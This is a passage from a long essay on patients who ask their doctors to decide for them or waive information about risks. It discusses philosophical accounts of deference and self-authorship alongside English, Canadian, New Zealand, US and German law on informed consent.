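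He must also act voluntarily. His waiver isn't valid if the urologist pressures him into it, for example by sighing at his questions or saying that sensible men leave such decisions to her. If he is in shock from the diagnosis, she can wait a few weeks. If Feinberg is right about the sliding scale, she should check that his choice is voluntary more carefully when he is likely to have surgery than when he is likely to have monitoring, which he can stop later.

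A man who sprinkles poison on his dinner, thinking it is salt, hasn't voluntarily chosen poison. Arneson uses this example to explain why Feinberg thinks some mistakes make a choice nonvoluntary. Patients who delegate can make a similar mistake. If a patient thinks he is leaving his urologist a purely technical question, he hasn't voluntarily left her the question of how much incontinence matters. She may not have a valid waiver until she corrects him.

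The waiver also needs limits. Wolff remarks that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he doesn't make the doctor his lawyer as well. If the man says "You choose" about surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, he doesn't permit his urologist to enroll him in a trial of a fourth treatment or to tell his daughter about the cancer. He has released the urologist only from the duties he meant to. If she can't tell which duties those are, she should ask him.

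Finally, he needs to be able to withdraw the authorisation in practice. A right to withdraw is of little use to a man who doesn't know he has it or is afraid of offending his doctor. She can tell him about it at the start, ask at each scheduled test whether he still wants her to decide, and check again before anything irreversible. A short delay before he can withdraw may not matter. The man in the locked room keeps his right although he has to wait until nine the next morning, and a day's wait would be harmless during monitoring, though not on the morning of an operation. If the patient loses capacity, someone else will have to judge whether the authorisation should continue, and he would do well to say beforehand who that should be.

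## Whether a life of deference can be self-governed

A man who lets his urologist choose one treatment still runs the rest of his life, and he can take the decision back. But someone could let another person decide almost everything for decades, free to stop at any time but never wanting to. In *Servility and self-respect* (1991), an essay from 1973, the philosopher Thomas Hill describes such a person, known among philosophers as the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain, and moves to a new city so that he can have a better job. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer in exchange for his giving way on other matters. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

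Hill thinks there is something morally wrong with servility, even though nobody else seems to have a right to complain if a servile person sacrifices only her own interests. He argues that she fails to respect herself. As he explains in another essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, people have equal basic rights as human beings and don't need to earn them. A servile person either doesn't realize that she has this equal status or values it less than she should. She lets others violate her rights at will, or too readily chooses not to use them. The philosopher Carol Hay explains why Hill counts this as a moral failing. People usually show a lack of respect for morality by violating someone else's rights, but the servile person shows it by acting as if her own equal standing didn't exist or didn't matter.

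A patient who says "you choose" also declines to use a right, but that doesn't make him servile. He can know that the decision is his and still let his doctor make it because he wants to avoid years of regret. A patient who thinks that people like him have no business choosing comes much closer to Hill's description of servility.

Even if Hill is right, the Deferential Wife might still be governing herself. She could be running her own life with too little self-respect, just as other people run theirs foolishly or selfishly.

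### Endorsement, answerability and control

On a procedural theory of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends on how she relates to her desires, whatever they are for. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the best-known version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but wishes he didn't want them. He isn't autonomous about smoking if he can't change his habits, but he would be if he could bring his desires and actions into line with what he wants to want. The Deferential Wife wants to please her husband and is glad that she wants to, so by this test she governs herself. Her life certainly has autonomy as accord, since it fits her deep commitments.

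Many feminist philosophers like procedural theories because these leave women free to value marriage, religion or dependence on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Marilyn Friedman goes as far as holding that a woman may autonomously stay with an abusive husband if her religious beliefs about marriage are what she "really cares about." She may know that staying puts her future autonomy at risk but think other things matter more. Friedman adds that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This seems reasonable, but it's awkward for a procedural theorist because it makes a person's degree of autonomy depend partly on what she values.

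The origin of the endorsement is also a problem. A hypnotist could give someone a desire and make her glad to have it. John Christman proposes asking whether she would reject the desire if she thought about how she had acquired it. Paul Benson objects that an oppressive upbringing can affect someone so deeply that even then she wouldn't reject the desires it gave her. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, suggests that deference is easier to reconcile with autonomy if we think of autonomy as something that happens over time.

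Andrea Westlund thinks autonomy depends on whether a person holds herself answerable for how she lives, not on whether she endorses it. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, recounts Westlund's example, in which a friend asks the Deferential Wife why she is moving to Minneapolis. All the reasons she gives refer to her husband. She says the move is a great opportunity for him and she's sure he has thought it through, and in the end she says, "I just want him to have what he wants; that's all."

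Westlund calls this deep deference. In her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), she says that a deeply deferential person may be capable of answering objections but doesn't expect herself to. She treats a challenge to her way of life as a question for someone else to answer. Another woman might defer just as much but feel that she owes people an answer when they ask why. Westlund would call the second woman autonomous, even if her answer turned out to be bad, provided she was open to finding that out.

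Most patients who delegate would pass this test easily. "She knows more than I do" and "I would torment myself" are the patient's own reasons. But Jackson points out that a kind man might be baffled if asked why he isn't cruel, since cruelty never occurs to him as an option. It would be strange to conclude that he doesn't govern himself. Westlund can reply that people needn't have defended their values already, as long as they would respond if challenged. Lee (2022) is sympathetic to Westlund but warns in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* that her test may favor people who express themselves well and may hide the effects of oppression.

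Marina Oshana judges autonomy more by a person's circumstances than by their state of mind. In her view, autonomous people have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives, so a serf whose lord controls how he lives isn't autonomous, however content he is. She also compares a woman under the Taliban who accepts having no control over her life with a woman who has control but wishes she didn't, and counts only the second as autonomous.

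Oshana's view is closer to autonomy as control, and it seems right about serfs. It works less well for a Deferential Wife who has her own income, supportive friends and a husband who couldn't stop her from doing as she liked. She has plenty of power over her life but uses it to do what he wants.

### Garnett's dilemma

Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, looks for an explanation that covers even this woman. He assumes that nobody threatens her and that deference isn't merely the best of several bad options. He admits this is unrealistic, because many women accept unequal marriages for money or social standing. But their problem, like that of someone who hands her purse to a mugger, lies in their circumstances. Garnett wants to know whether there is anything nonautonomous about deference that a woman has come to value for itself.

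Garnett thinks existing theories face a dilemma. If self-government means government by a person's true self, a theorist has to say what belongs to that self. Modern theorists usually say it includes what the person endorses, values or identifies with. But people vary so much that any value could meet these conditions, including a devotion to obeying one's husband. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self.

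Suppose instead that self-government has nothing to do with a true self. A theorist who says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because her values are false, for example because she believes that men matter more than women, then has to explain why a mistake about values is a failure of self-rule. Garnett calls this the intension problem. Countries often govern themselves badly without ceasing to govern themselves, and the same could be true of her. Saying that only beliefs leading to subordination undermine autonomy doesn't solve the problem. A woman who believes she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may soon lose her self-government, but that doesn't show that she lacks it today.

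Garnett avoids the dilemma by starting from Oshana's idea that part of being self-ruled is not being ruled by someone else. He can then ask whether the husband rules the Deferential Wife, without having to say what her true self is.

### Following someone's will and following their judgment

Garnett thinks the husband rules his wife through what he calls her practical deference. A person defers practically when she treats the fact that someone else wants something as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about, whatever it is. The Deferential Wife invites certain guests because her husband wants them there. If he had wanted different guests, she would have had just as strong a reason to invite those.

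A robber's victim is in a similar position. He has a strong reason to hand over his money, but he would have an equally strong reason to hand over his ring or stand on one leg if the robber demanded that. The robber has to create this reason with a threat, while the Deferential Wife already treats her husband's wishes as reasons of this kind. Garnett concludes that she has subjected herself to a form of rule by another person.

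Deferring to an expert is different, and Garnett uses an example to show why. Suppose a doctor recommends medicine X. While she is out of the room, her patient reads an email on her screen and learns that she has a grudge against him, wants him to take X because it will harm him, and thinks Y would be best for him. If he still trusts her expertise, he should take Y, following her judgment rather than her wishes.

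This test suggests that the man with prostate cancer is not like the Deferential Wife. If he learned that his urologist wanted him to have surgery because she needed the practice, he would presumably still want to know what she thought was best for him. He may also want her to settle the part of the decision that doesn't depend on expertise, but he needn't treat her wishes as important in themselves. He may just want the matter settled, which he could also do by tossing a coin, and nobody thinks that people give up governing themselves when they do that.

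Garnett also distinguishes deference from love. Suppose an elderly father wants to move in with his daughter, but he needs so much care that he would be better off in a care home. If she only wants to obey him, she takes him in, but if she acts out of love, she may refuse, because she cares about his interests as well as his wishes. His wishes still count, since a refusal might hurt him badly, but she weighs that hurt along with everything else that affects him.

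Garnett imagines a Doting Wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own. She serves his interests rather than his wishes, so she won't help him smoke. Garnett denies that she lacks autonomy, because if she did, so would the devoted parent of a baby and two spouses who doted on each other. The problem with her marriage is that both partners look after the husband's interests and neither looks after hers, so he is taking unfair advantage of her. Mutual doting would solve this problem. Practical deference can't be mutual, because if each spouse wanted only what the other wanted, neither would want anything in particular.

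Someone who seems to defer may be following her own preferences. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, designer clothes and a traditional marriage, and who finds a husband with the same tastes. She seems to do whatever he asks, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Similarly, a patient might pick a urologist known for preferring monitoring, but would switch doctors if the urologist recommended surgery.

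Real deference can also be hard to spot. Some people always find independent reasons for doing what another person wants, though these reasons never motivate them. Garnett thinks this explains why deferential people so often give poor answers when someone challenges them. But some of them are open about deferring, so he rejects Westlund's view that their lack of autonomy consists in failing to answer.

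### Choosing to let another person rule

Garnett accepts that the Deferential Wife chose her life, but denies that this makes the life itself autonomous. He compares her to a soldier who has always dreamed of serving her country and freely enlists. The soldier goes to a combat zone, where she has to obey orders and can't leave her post. She has autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy. Garnett says that she has second-order autonomy, because she freely chose the arrangement under which others make her choices, but lacks first-order autonomy over those choices.

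The Deferential Wife has more freedom than the soldier because she would not be shot for disobeying. Garnett credits her with second-order autonomy because she can set aside her husband's wishes whenever she likes. He applies the distinction to single decisions as well as whole lives, so a person who defers practically in one decision is nonautonomous in that decision, even if she freely chose to defer.

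Garnett's last main example is a young man who dreams of becoming an architect. His father tells him to take over the family farm, and he obeys because he believes children should defer to their parents. He never decides that this was a mistake, but he often thinks about the life he would have had. The table compares his life with three alternatives. The last isn't in Garnett, but it follows from Garnett's account.

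| What happens | First-order autonomy | Second-order autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| He becomes an architect because he wants to | Yes | Yes |
| He farms because he defers to his father | No | Yes |
| His father makes him farm at gunpoint | No | No |
| He wants his father to choose, but his father makes him decide for himself | Yes | No |

Garnett thinks a fully self-authored life needs both kinds of autonomy. He compares the young man to a novelist who decides to use someone else's plot. The novelist controls the book but is less fully its author than if she had invented the plot herself. Similarly, the man's life is partly "ghost-written" because he lives out a story his father dictated, though he is still more the author of his life than if his father had forced him at gunpoint.

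The comparison with novels is less helpful than it looks. Shakespeare took most of his plots from other writers, and few people think this made him any less the author of *Hamlet*. But he could change a plot whenever he saw a way to improve it, while the young man does what his father wants even though he would prefer something else. So the problem seems to be that another person's wishes override his own, not that the idea came from someone else.

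The comparison with robbery is also open to doubt. The Deferential Wife can end her husband's power over her by changing her mind, which a robber's victim can't do, so it may seem exaggerated to say that her husband rules her. Garnett can answer that he already grants her this second-order autonomy, and that her husband's wishes still settle what she does while she defers. That seems right, but it makes her loss considerably smaller than the victim's.

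Garnett concludes that if living a self-authored life is a central part of living well, a life of deference is worse in that respect, although it may be better overall than many independent lives. He adds that, other things being equal, it is wrong to bring up daughters to defer to men, or servants to defer to their masters, because doing so harms them.

### Does self-authorship bind someone who doesn't want it?

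The conclusion is conditional, so someone may agree with everything Garnett says about deference and still ask why self-authorship should matter to a person who has no interest in it.

One answer is that some things are good for people whether or not they value them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Jon Elster's use of the fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. The grapes would still have been good for him. Similarly, the Deferential Wife may not care about running her own life because she grew up believing women shouldn't. It would be odd if her parents could make self-authorship worthless to her simply by teaching her not to want it.

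The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald) defends the opposite view in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990). He argues that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it as valuable. For example, he denies that other people's love makes a misanthrope's life much better if the misanthrope thinks it is worthless. For the same reason, forcing an unbeliever to pray wouldn't make his life more devout in any valuable way. On this view, the Deferential Wife loses nothing by lacking self-authorship, since she sees no value in it.

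Dworkin's view is too strong as a claim about everything that is good for people. A man who believes he deserves to suffer is still better off if his headache goes away. The view is more plausible for goods that depend on a person's attitude, such as friendship or faith, and self-authorship looks like one of these. But it has the same problem with upbringing that procedural theories of autonomy have. Dworkin doesn't count endorsement produced by manipulation. If a woman's upbringing can make her endorsement of deference worthless as evidence, it can presumably do the same to her indifference to self-authorship.

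A compromise is that self-authorship does a person some good even if he doesn't value it, but more if he does. This would explain why we might regret that the young farmer never became an architect and still think he would have gained less from a career he felt guilty about.

The two sides disagree more about what is good than about what to do. Garnett points out that once someone wants to live under another person's will, he can't have a fully self-authored life either way. If he gets what he wants, someone else directs his life. If he doesn't, he has to direct it against his will. So a doctor who makes a reluctant patient decide gives him first-order autonomy but reduces his second-order autonomy. Even if self-authorship is good for everyone, she can't give him all of it by insisting that he decide. The disagreement matters more for parents and teachers, who influence whether children will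 want to make their own decisions.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy is necessary for living well in societies like ours, which are built around individual choice. People in these societies choose their own jobs, homes and spouses, and someone who can't make such choices successfully can't prosper. Autonomy may matter less in a society that assigns people their roles, but people in a choice-based society need it whether or not they care about it.

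Raz sets a fairly demanding standard for autonomy, which requires worthwhile options as well as the ability to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his example of a woman on a desert island who is hunted by a wild animal. She makes decisions all day but isn't capable of autonomy, because her options are so limited.

Raz's claim about choice-based societies is partly empirical, and it seems to have exceptions. Members of some close-knit religious communities in liberal countries leave decisions about marriage and work largely to their elders and appear to live well. Raz might reply that they live less well than they appear to, or that their communities are in effect small societies that aren't based on choice. The second reply would weaken his claim considerably, because a marriage could count as such a society too.

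Raz's argument is about a person's life as a whole. A man who has chosen his career, his wife and his urologist can prosper in such a society without choosing between surgery and monitoring. The argument applies more directly to the Deferential Wife, but Garnett notes that Raz is cautious about whether someone who chooses to give up autonomy still has an autonomous life, saying only that this "raises tricky issues."

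A life spent deferring to someone else seems likely to lack something good, even for a person who doesn't miss it. The case for saying the same about letting someone else make one medical decision is very weak.

### A worse life, a duty to oneself, and interference

People who find deference troubling often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that deferring makes a person's life go less well, that he has a duty to himself not to defer, and that other people may refuse to let him defer, or may override his decision to do so.

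A worse life doesn't by itself imply a duty to live a better one. Someone who never learns to enjoy music misses something good, but he hasn't wronged himself. A duty requires another premise, and according to Rebecca Hannah Smith, Daniel Silvermint supplies one by arguing that people have moral duties toward their own well-being, which require them to resist oppression. Hill bases his account of duty on the failure to value one's moral rights rather than on well-being, so the duty could apply even if the Deferential Wife were better off than any independent woman she knew.

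Such a duty would also have limits. Hay argues that women have a duty to themselves to confront sexual harassment, but as Vasanthakumar (2023) notes in *Other Regarding Aspects of the Duty of Self Respect*, other considerations, such as the cost to the woman, can defeat this duty. If a duty not to defer works the same way, exhaustion or dread could easily defeat it for someone newly diagnosed with cancer. Philosophers also disagree about whether to blame people who fall short. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two arguments that the wife's circumstances excuse her servility, but allows that they can sometimes *justify* what she does, when it amounts to a protest against an attempt to degrade her.

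Even if she has a duty to herself, it doesn't follow that anyone else may enforce it. A gifted pianist may owe it to herself to practice, but her neighbors can't force her to. Hill's account faced this difficulty from the start, because it can explain what is wrong with servility without giving other people a right to complain about it, let alone stop it.

A worse life justifies interference only if others may improve a competent adult's life against her will. Moving from a worse life to interference is more tempting because helping people is usually good, but Garnett doesn't accept that premise in the Deferential Wife's case. He says her choice of marriage may demand the same moral respect as other people's autonomous choices. Christman (2022) writes in *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation* that, on a broadly liberal view, respecting someone's autonomy means in some sense accepting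 her values even when they seem self-destructive.

Her choices *within* the marriage lack first-order autonomy, but so do many choices that we still respect. In *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* (2008), Rebecca Walker describes William, who must exercise at home after knee surgery or risk permanent damage to his walking. He wants to do the exercises and believes they will work, but never gets round to them. Walker counts this as a failure of self-rule, yet it would not entitle a physiotherapist to force him to exercise. Walker argues that doctors should respect the autonomous person instead of asking whether each of his choices is autonomous.

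People who want to interfere may also misjudge the person. Lee imagines Jane, a contented housewife who gets annoyed when feminists tell her that she has merely absorbed oppressive norms. Jane might be mistaken about herself, but anyone who declares her nonautonomous without asking for her reasons treats her as though she had nothing to add, and could easily be wrong about why she lives as she does. Lee therefore thinks the burden of proof should be high.

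We can accept this without saying that all is well with Jane's life. In *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024), Laura Martin uses autonomy as a standard for judging whether social practices are just. She holds that showing someone's autonomy is diminished doesn't necessarily justify disrespecting or excluding them. If girls learn that their ambitions don't matter, we have a reason to change what they learn, even if we have no right to overrule the women they become.

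A doctor should sometimes refuse to act on a deferential person's word. Garnett imagines the Deferential Wife asking for euthanasia mainly because her husband wants her to, and answering a request to join a complex medical study with "ask my husband." He thinks both cases raise doubts about whether she can validly consent, though he doesn't try to settle them. If those doubts are justified, the doctor's reason for refusing is that she may not have given permission at all. That reason would be just as good if deference made her life go very well. The doubt is much more serious when the result is death than when she asks her husband which of two similar antibiotics to take.

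Refusing to take charge of someone is also different from overriding her. The husband could refuse to let his wishes settle everything, and he probably should, because otherwise he is taking advantage of her. A urologist who is reluctant to take responsibility for a patient's choice may decline to make it. Neither needs to claim authority over how the other person lives. Someone who forbids the Deferential Wife to follow her husband to Minneapolis does claim that authority, and expects her to obey a stranger instead. A friend who thinks she is wasting her life can still tell her so and keep asking why she wants to go.

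## How the law treats patients who waive informed consent

Suppose the man with prostate cancer tells his urologist that he doesn't want to hear what might go wrong. She recommends surgery, he agrees, and the operation leaves him incontinent. If he sues her for not warning him, she will want to argue that he asked her not to. Judges and legislators in several countries accept some version of that defense, but they disagree about how a patient must ask not to be told and how much the doctor must tell him anyway.

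### What the patient gives up

A patient who "waives informed consent" almost always releases his doctor only from informing him. He still has to agree to the treatment.

The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician didn't tell her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk, because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities, and the UK Supreme Court found for the mother. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

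The judges in Mrs Montgomery's case added that a doctor needn't discuss risks with someone who "makes it clear that she would prefer not to discuss the matter." They made no similar exception for consent itself, which a doctor must have before interfering with the body of any adult able to give it. Mrs Montgomery hadn't asked to avoid discussing the risks, so the remark about waiver wasn't needed to decide her case and doesn't strictly bind later courts, though few are likely to ignore it.

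English-speaking courts can separate disclosure from consent because they treat failing to disclose risks and failing to obtain consent as different wrongs. *Resolving the Uncertainty Following Harman v Director of Proceedings* (Crombie, 2020) traces the distinction through several countries. In *Reibl v Hughes* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a surgeon who operates without any consent commits battery, while one who has consent but didn't mention the risks may be liable for negligence. A man who agrees to have his prostate removed but refuses to hear about incontinence has still consented to the operation. The English judge Lord Scarman described consent of this kind as free, though not informed.

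Under the German Civil Code, a patient's consent has no effect unless the doctor has informed him first or an exception applies. Petraschke (2025) explains in *Ärztliche Aufklärungs- und Einwilligungsformulare* that German courts regard every medical intervention as a bodily injury, which the patient's consent makes lawful. If a patient's waiver turns out to be invalid, his consent is therefore invalid too, but he can claim damages only if his health has suffered.

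### Where the exception comes from

American courts recognised the exception as early as 1972, when the Supreme Court of California wrote in *Cobbs v. Grant* that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to be told about them. Some states have put the rule into statute. New York's public health law gives doctors a defence if the patient assured them that he would have the treatment whatever the risk, or that he didn't want the information.

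*Informed Consent for All! No Exceptions* (Grimm, 2007) lists waiver as one of the three most commonly recognised exceptions to informed consent. The others are emergencies in which the patient can't decide, and therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold information that would harm the patient. Grimm quotes the legal scholar Alan Meisel, whose 1979 article traced the exceptions to the value society places on health, and disclosure and consent to the value it places on individualism.

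Meisel's explanation fits emergencies and therapeutic privilege, where insisting on informed consent might physically harm the patient. It fits waiver less well, because declining to hear about incontinence does not obviously improve a man's health. Waiver seems to rest on the same principle as the informed consent rule itself, that a patient may decide how his doctor treats him, including how much she tells him.

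New Zealand's legislation protects patients without mentioning waiver. Its code of patients' rights forbids a doctor to treat anyone who hasn't made an informed choice and given informed consent, unless a statute, the common law or another part of the code provides otherwise. A patient can therefore waive the right to information only if the common law allows it.

The High Court had a chance to decide whether a patient can waive informed consent in *Harman v Director of Proceedings* (2009). A woman consulted Mr Harman, a cosmetic surgeon, about a breast reduction, and they also discussed an operation on her abdomen and liposuction of her upper arms. When he began to explain where he would cut her abdomen, she told him she didn't want the "gory details," and he didn't press her. He did all three procedures at once. She developed infections and lost a nipple. A disciplinary tribunal found that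 he had not obtained properly informed consent and that he should have pressed her to listen.

On appeal, Justice Wild considered foreign judgments. In *Reibl*, the Canadian court thought a patient who waives any discussion of risks presents no difficulty. In the Australian case *F v R* (1983), Chief Justice King wrote that a doctor needn't "inflict" unwanted information on patients, many of whom are happy to leave all decisions to their doctors. These were side remarks, like the passage in *Montgomery*. Justice Wild concluded that the position in New Zealand was uncertain, but that a surgeon should probably insist that the patient hear enough detail, at least before major, high-risk surgery.

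Crombie thinks the ruling in *Harman* gave too much weight to the surgeons who testified and too little to foreign judges and New Zealand's Medical Council, which had accepted since 2002 that patients could waive information. The legal scholar Peter Skegg adds that Parliament meant the code to protect patients' rights, so it would be odd if it had taken away their existing right to decline information. Both points seem right to me, but *Harman* was a poor case for making them, because it isn't clear that the patient waived information about risk. As Skegg notes, a patient who doesn't want the gory details of an operation has hardly refused to hear that it might go wrong.

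### Who has to ask

A lawsuit in the US state of Georgia shows why it matters who suggests the waiver. According to *Lawsuit questions use of informed consent waiver* (1999), Stacey Mullen sued the surgeon Camran Nezhat over an operation for endometriosis. She had signed a hospital form headed "Waiver of Right to Receive Information," but hadn't asked for it. Nezhat's lawyer said the surgeon had explained the risks and then picked up the wrong form, because the hospital kept its waivers next to the ordinary consent forms. The judge still ruled that the waiver prevented her from suing over lack of informed consent.

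This result is troubling because, by both sides' accounts, nobody had meant to waive anything. Steve Johnson, a risk manager at another Georgia health system, sensibly concluded that doctors should never suggest a waiver. He wanted the idea to come from the patient and the notes to record that it did. He also proposed requiring doctors to get the form from the risk manager, who could then remind them how to use it.

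In Germany, section 630e(3) of the Civil Code excuses a doctor from informing a patient who has *expressly* waived the information. A waiver clause in a pre-printed treatment contract would probably not protect a surgeon, however. Petraschke reports that legal commentators unanimously consider such clauses ineffective, because no patient would expect to find one there. Patients assume that a doctor will tell them about risks and alternatives, so a signature at the bottom of a page is poor evidence that they chose to give up that information.

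English law falls in between. The patient has to make her wishes clear, and in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* the court accepted that a doctor may need to judge whether she has done so. The judges denied that this takes medical expertise, so doctors can't defend themselves by showing that other doctors would also have withheld the information. In *F v R*, Chief Justice King was more lenient, requiring only that doctors take reasonable care in working out what the patient really wanted. That seems too lenient, given how often clinicians in Strull's survey misjudged what their patients wanted.

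The request not to be informed must also come from the patient. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them not to withhold information because someone close to the patient asks them to. Doctors may withhold it on their own initiative only in very exceptional cases, where sharing it would cause serious harm, by which the GMC means more than upsetting the patient or leading him to refuse treatment.

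### What he must hear anyway

A patient who has waived information may still have to hear some of it. The GMC's *Decision making and consent* (2020, last updated December 2024) gives the most detailed guidance on how much.

If a capable patient asks the doctor to decide for him, the GMC says she should tell him that nobody else can make the decision. She should explain that he needs some basic information, usually what the options are and what each is meant to achieve. If he has picked an option but doesn't want the details, she should still tell him whether it is invasive, how much pain to expect, how to prepare, and whether it carries any risk of serious harm. She should also try to find out why he doesn't want to be involved, since he may be anxious or overwhelmed and need time.

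A doctor may be able to satisfy both the court in *Montgomery* and the regulator by telling a patient that an operation carries a risk of serious harm, without saying what the harm is or how often it happens. If the regulator requires more than that, its rule would be stricter than *Montgomery*, where the judges let patients decline to discuss risks at all.

Some patients refuse to hear even basic information about their treatment. The doctor then has to judge whether their consent is valid, and the UK's General Medical Council advises her to consider consulting a supervisor, professional association or medical defence body. Their consent is more likely to be valid if the treatment is well established for their condition and she has reason to think they would rather be treated than do nothing.

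Crombie proposes that the minimum should rise with the risk. She would allow no waiver when a harm is both serious and likely, when the doctor thinks the patient would refuse the treatment if he knew more, or perhaps when the patient might die. But she thinks doctors can more reasonably accept a waiver from someone who will die without treatment than from someone having elective surgery.

I think her rule about patients who would refuse if they knew more is the most useful part of the proposal. A doctor who expects the truth to change a patient's mind has a motive to welcome a waiver, and Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician had the same motive for saying nothing. A flat ban on waivers where death is possible is harder to defend, because many worthwhile operations carry a small risk of death and a patient may know this without wanting to discuss it.

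### Recording a waiver and ending it

In 2019 New Zealand's Medical Council told doctors to record that a patient had declined information, explore and record his reasons, and tell him he could change his mind. Crombie would also have the patient sign. A note of his reasons is probably better evidence than a signature, as the Georgia case suggests, because a note such as "Doesn't want figures, says they kept him awake after his heart operation" is unlikely to result from someone picking up the wrong form.

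According to Petraschke, a German doctor has to prove that she informed her patient, often years after a conversation she no longer remembers. Courts treat a signed consent form as an indication that the conversation took place, but not as full proof, because patients sign these forms in a hurry without reading them.

A patient who has waived disclosure can end the waiver by asking what could go wrong, and is then entitled to an answer. In *Reibl*, the patient asked about the risks of an operation on an artery in his neck and was told only that he would be better off with the operation than without it. He had a massive stroke during the surgery, and the court held that the surgeon had breached his duty to disclose.

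### Can a patient waive information he hasn't heard?

A waiver, like consent, is supposed to be informed, but this can seem impossible. If a urologist tells her patient that surgery can cause incontinence, so that he knows what he is declining to hear, he has already heard it. If she doesn't tell him, he doesn't know what he is giving up.

According to George Smith's *The Vagaries of Informed Consent*, the philosopher Terrance McConnell holds in his book *Inalienable Rights* (2000) that doctors aren't obliged to comply when patients ask not to be told, because such a waiver is valid only if it is both voluntary and informed. If the waiver is invalid, a doctor who went along with the request out of kindness would still be failing in her duty to inform.

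Smith himself goes nearly to the opposite extreme. He thinks that when patients can't face a decision and ask the doctor to make it, she not only may but should. Gerald Dworkin has argued, in a passage Crombie quotes, that if a patient has knowingly and freely asked not to be informed or consulted, seeking his informed consent would violate his autonomy. But McConnell would deny that a patient can make this request *knowingly*, so Dworkin needs to explain what the patient has to know.

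A patient can know what kind of information she is declining without hearing it. In *Montgomery*, the judges likened a patient who declines to hear about risks to someone who ignores the leaflet that comes with her medicine. She knows that the leaflet lists side effects, that some of them may be nasty, and that she could read it if she wanted to. Crombie similarly distinguishes a patient who has some idea of the nature of what he is refusing from one who doesn't know that there are any risks.

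How much he needs to know about the kind depends on the decision. The urologist could tell her patient progressively more:

| What she tells him | What he then knows |
|---|---|
| "There are things I would normally tell you." | That there is information he hasn't heard |
| "They include ways the treatment could go wrong." | That there are risks |
| "Some are permanent, and they differ between the treatments." | That his choice could affect the rest of his life |
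| "Surgery can leave men incontinent." | One of the risks |
| "This is how often it happens." | How likely it is |

The second statement might be enough for an antibiotic. The man with prostate cancer needs the third, or he may wrongly think the choice is purely technical. He doesn't need the fourth or fifth to understand what he is refusing. He should also know that he is entitled to the rest, and that he can refuse treatment. She can tell him all this without naming any side effects.

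McConnell might reply that the third statement is too vague to be useful. A man who could live with impotence but not with incontinence can't tell from it which he is risking. That's true, and he takes a gamble by declining to hear more. But people can validly agree to a gamble if they know they are gambling, and Crombie's rule would catch the worst cases. If the man has already mentioned that he dreads incontinence, his urologist has reason to think the truth about surgery might change his mind, so she shouldn't rely on his waiver to operate.

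The distinction breaks down when the kind gives away the content. A doctor can't say "there is something about your life expectancy that I'd normally tell you" without telling the patient most of it. Here the best she can do is ask in advance, before she knows the answer herself, what sort of news he would want. (Genetic tests raise the same problem, and some treaties deal with refusals of information about one's own health.)

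### Grimm's case for no exceptions

Grimm argues for abolishing waiver only in medical research, although his title suggests he would abolish it altogether. Research subjects face a greater risk of harm and may get no benefit. They may also feel pressure to take part because they fear their care will suffer if they refuse. Grimm worries that advances in genetic medicine will bring further exceptions, until little of the rule is left.

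This argument is fairly convincing for research. Grimm quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation that people will do anything to recover their health. A sick man who tells a researcher to skip explaining the risks may be hoping for a cure that the study wasn't meant to provide. A doctor's advice can make up for some of what a patient doesn't know, because the doctor is supposed to be choosing for his sake, but a researcher also wants to complete a study.

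The argument is much weaker for ordinary treatment. If hospitals handed out waivers routinely, the informed consent requirement could lose its force, but the German approach to pre-printed clauses prevents that while still allowing a waiver for the few patients who really want one. Grimm also cites a British study in which 39% of stroke patients didn't know that "one in four" means 25%. He uses it to show how hard it is to obtain informed consent, but it is also a reason against giving figures to patients who have asked not to hear them.

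### The same patient in England and Germany

Suppose the man is being treated in England and says, "You choose, and spare me the details." His urologist has to tell him that she can't make the decision for him. She should ask why he is reluctant, and she can offer him a few weeks to think. She then explains in a sentence or two each what surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring involve and what they are meant to achieve.

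After that, the doctor can recommend monitoring and ask whether the patient agrees. If he accepts her advice, he has legally made the decision himself, though in practice she chose, and he may not notice the difference. She can leave out the rates of metastasis and incontinence if he has made clear that he doesn't want them. But she can't treat his agreement as consent to everything that follows over the years. If a test result later calls for a biopsy, she will need his consent to that too.

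If the patient refuses to hear even a short explanation, the GMC's test weighs against surgery. Removing the prostate is a well-established treatment, but his doctor would also want some reason to believe that he prefers treatment to doing nothing, and with early prostate cancer that is largely what he has to decide. Monitoring would be much easier for her to justify, because it leaves the other options open for now.

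A German urologist has a longer list of duties. According to Uniklinik Freiburg's *Provision of information before treatment measures* (2022), the law requires her to explain the treatment's nature, extent, expected consequences, risks, necessity, urgency and prospects of success, as well as the alternatives. She must do this in conversation, and a leaflet can only supplement it. But in November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2024) ruled that a patient need only learn of the chances and risks "in broad outline," and get a general idea of the dangers that neither plays them down nor exaggerates them. So she might first offer him a short version, which he may find he can bear.

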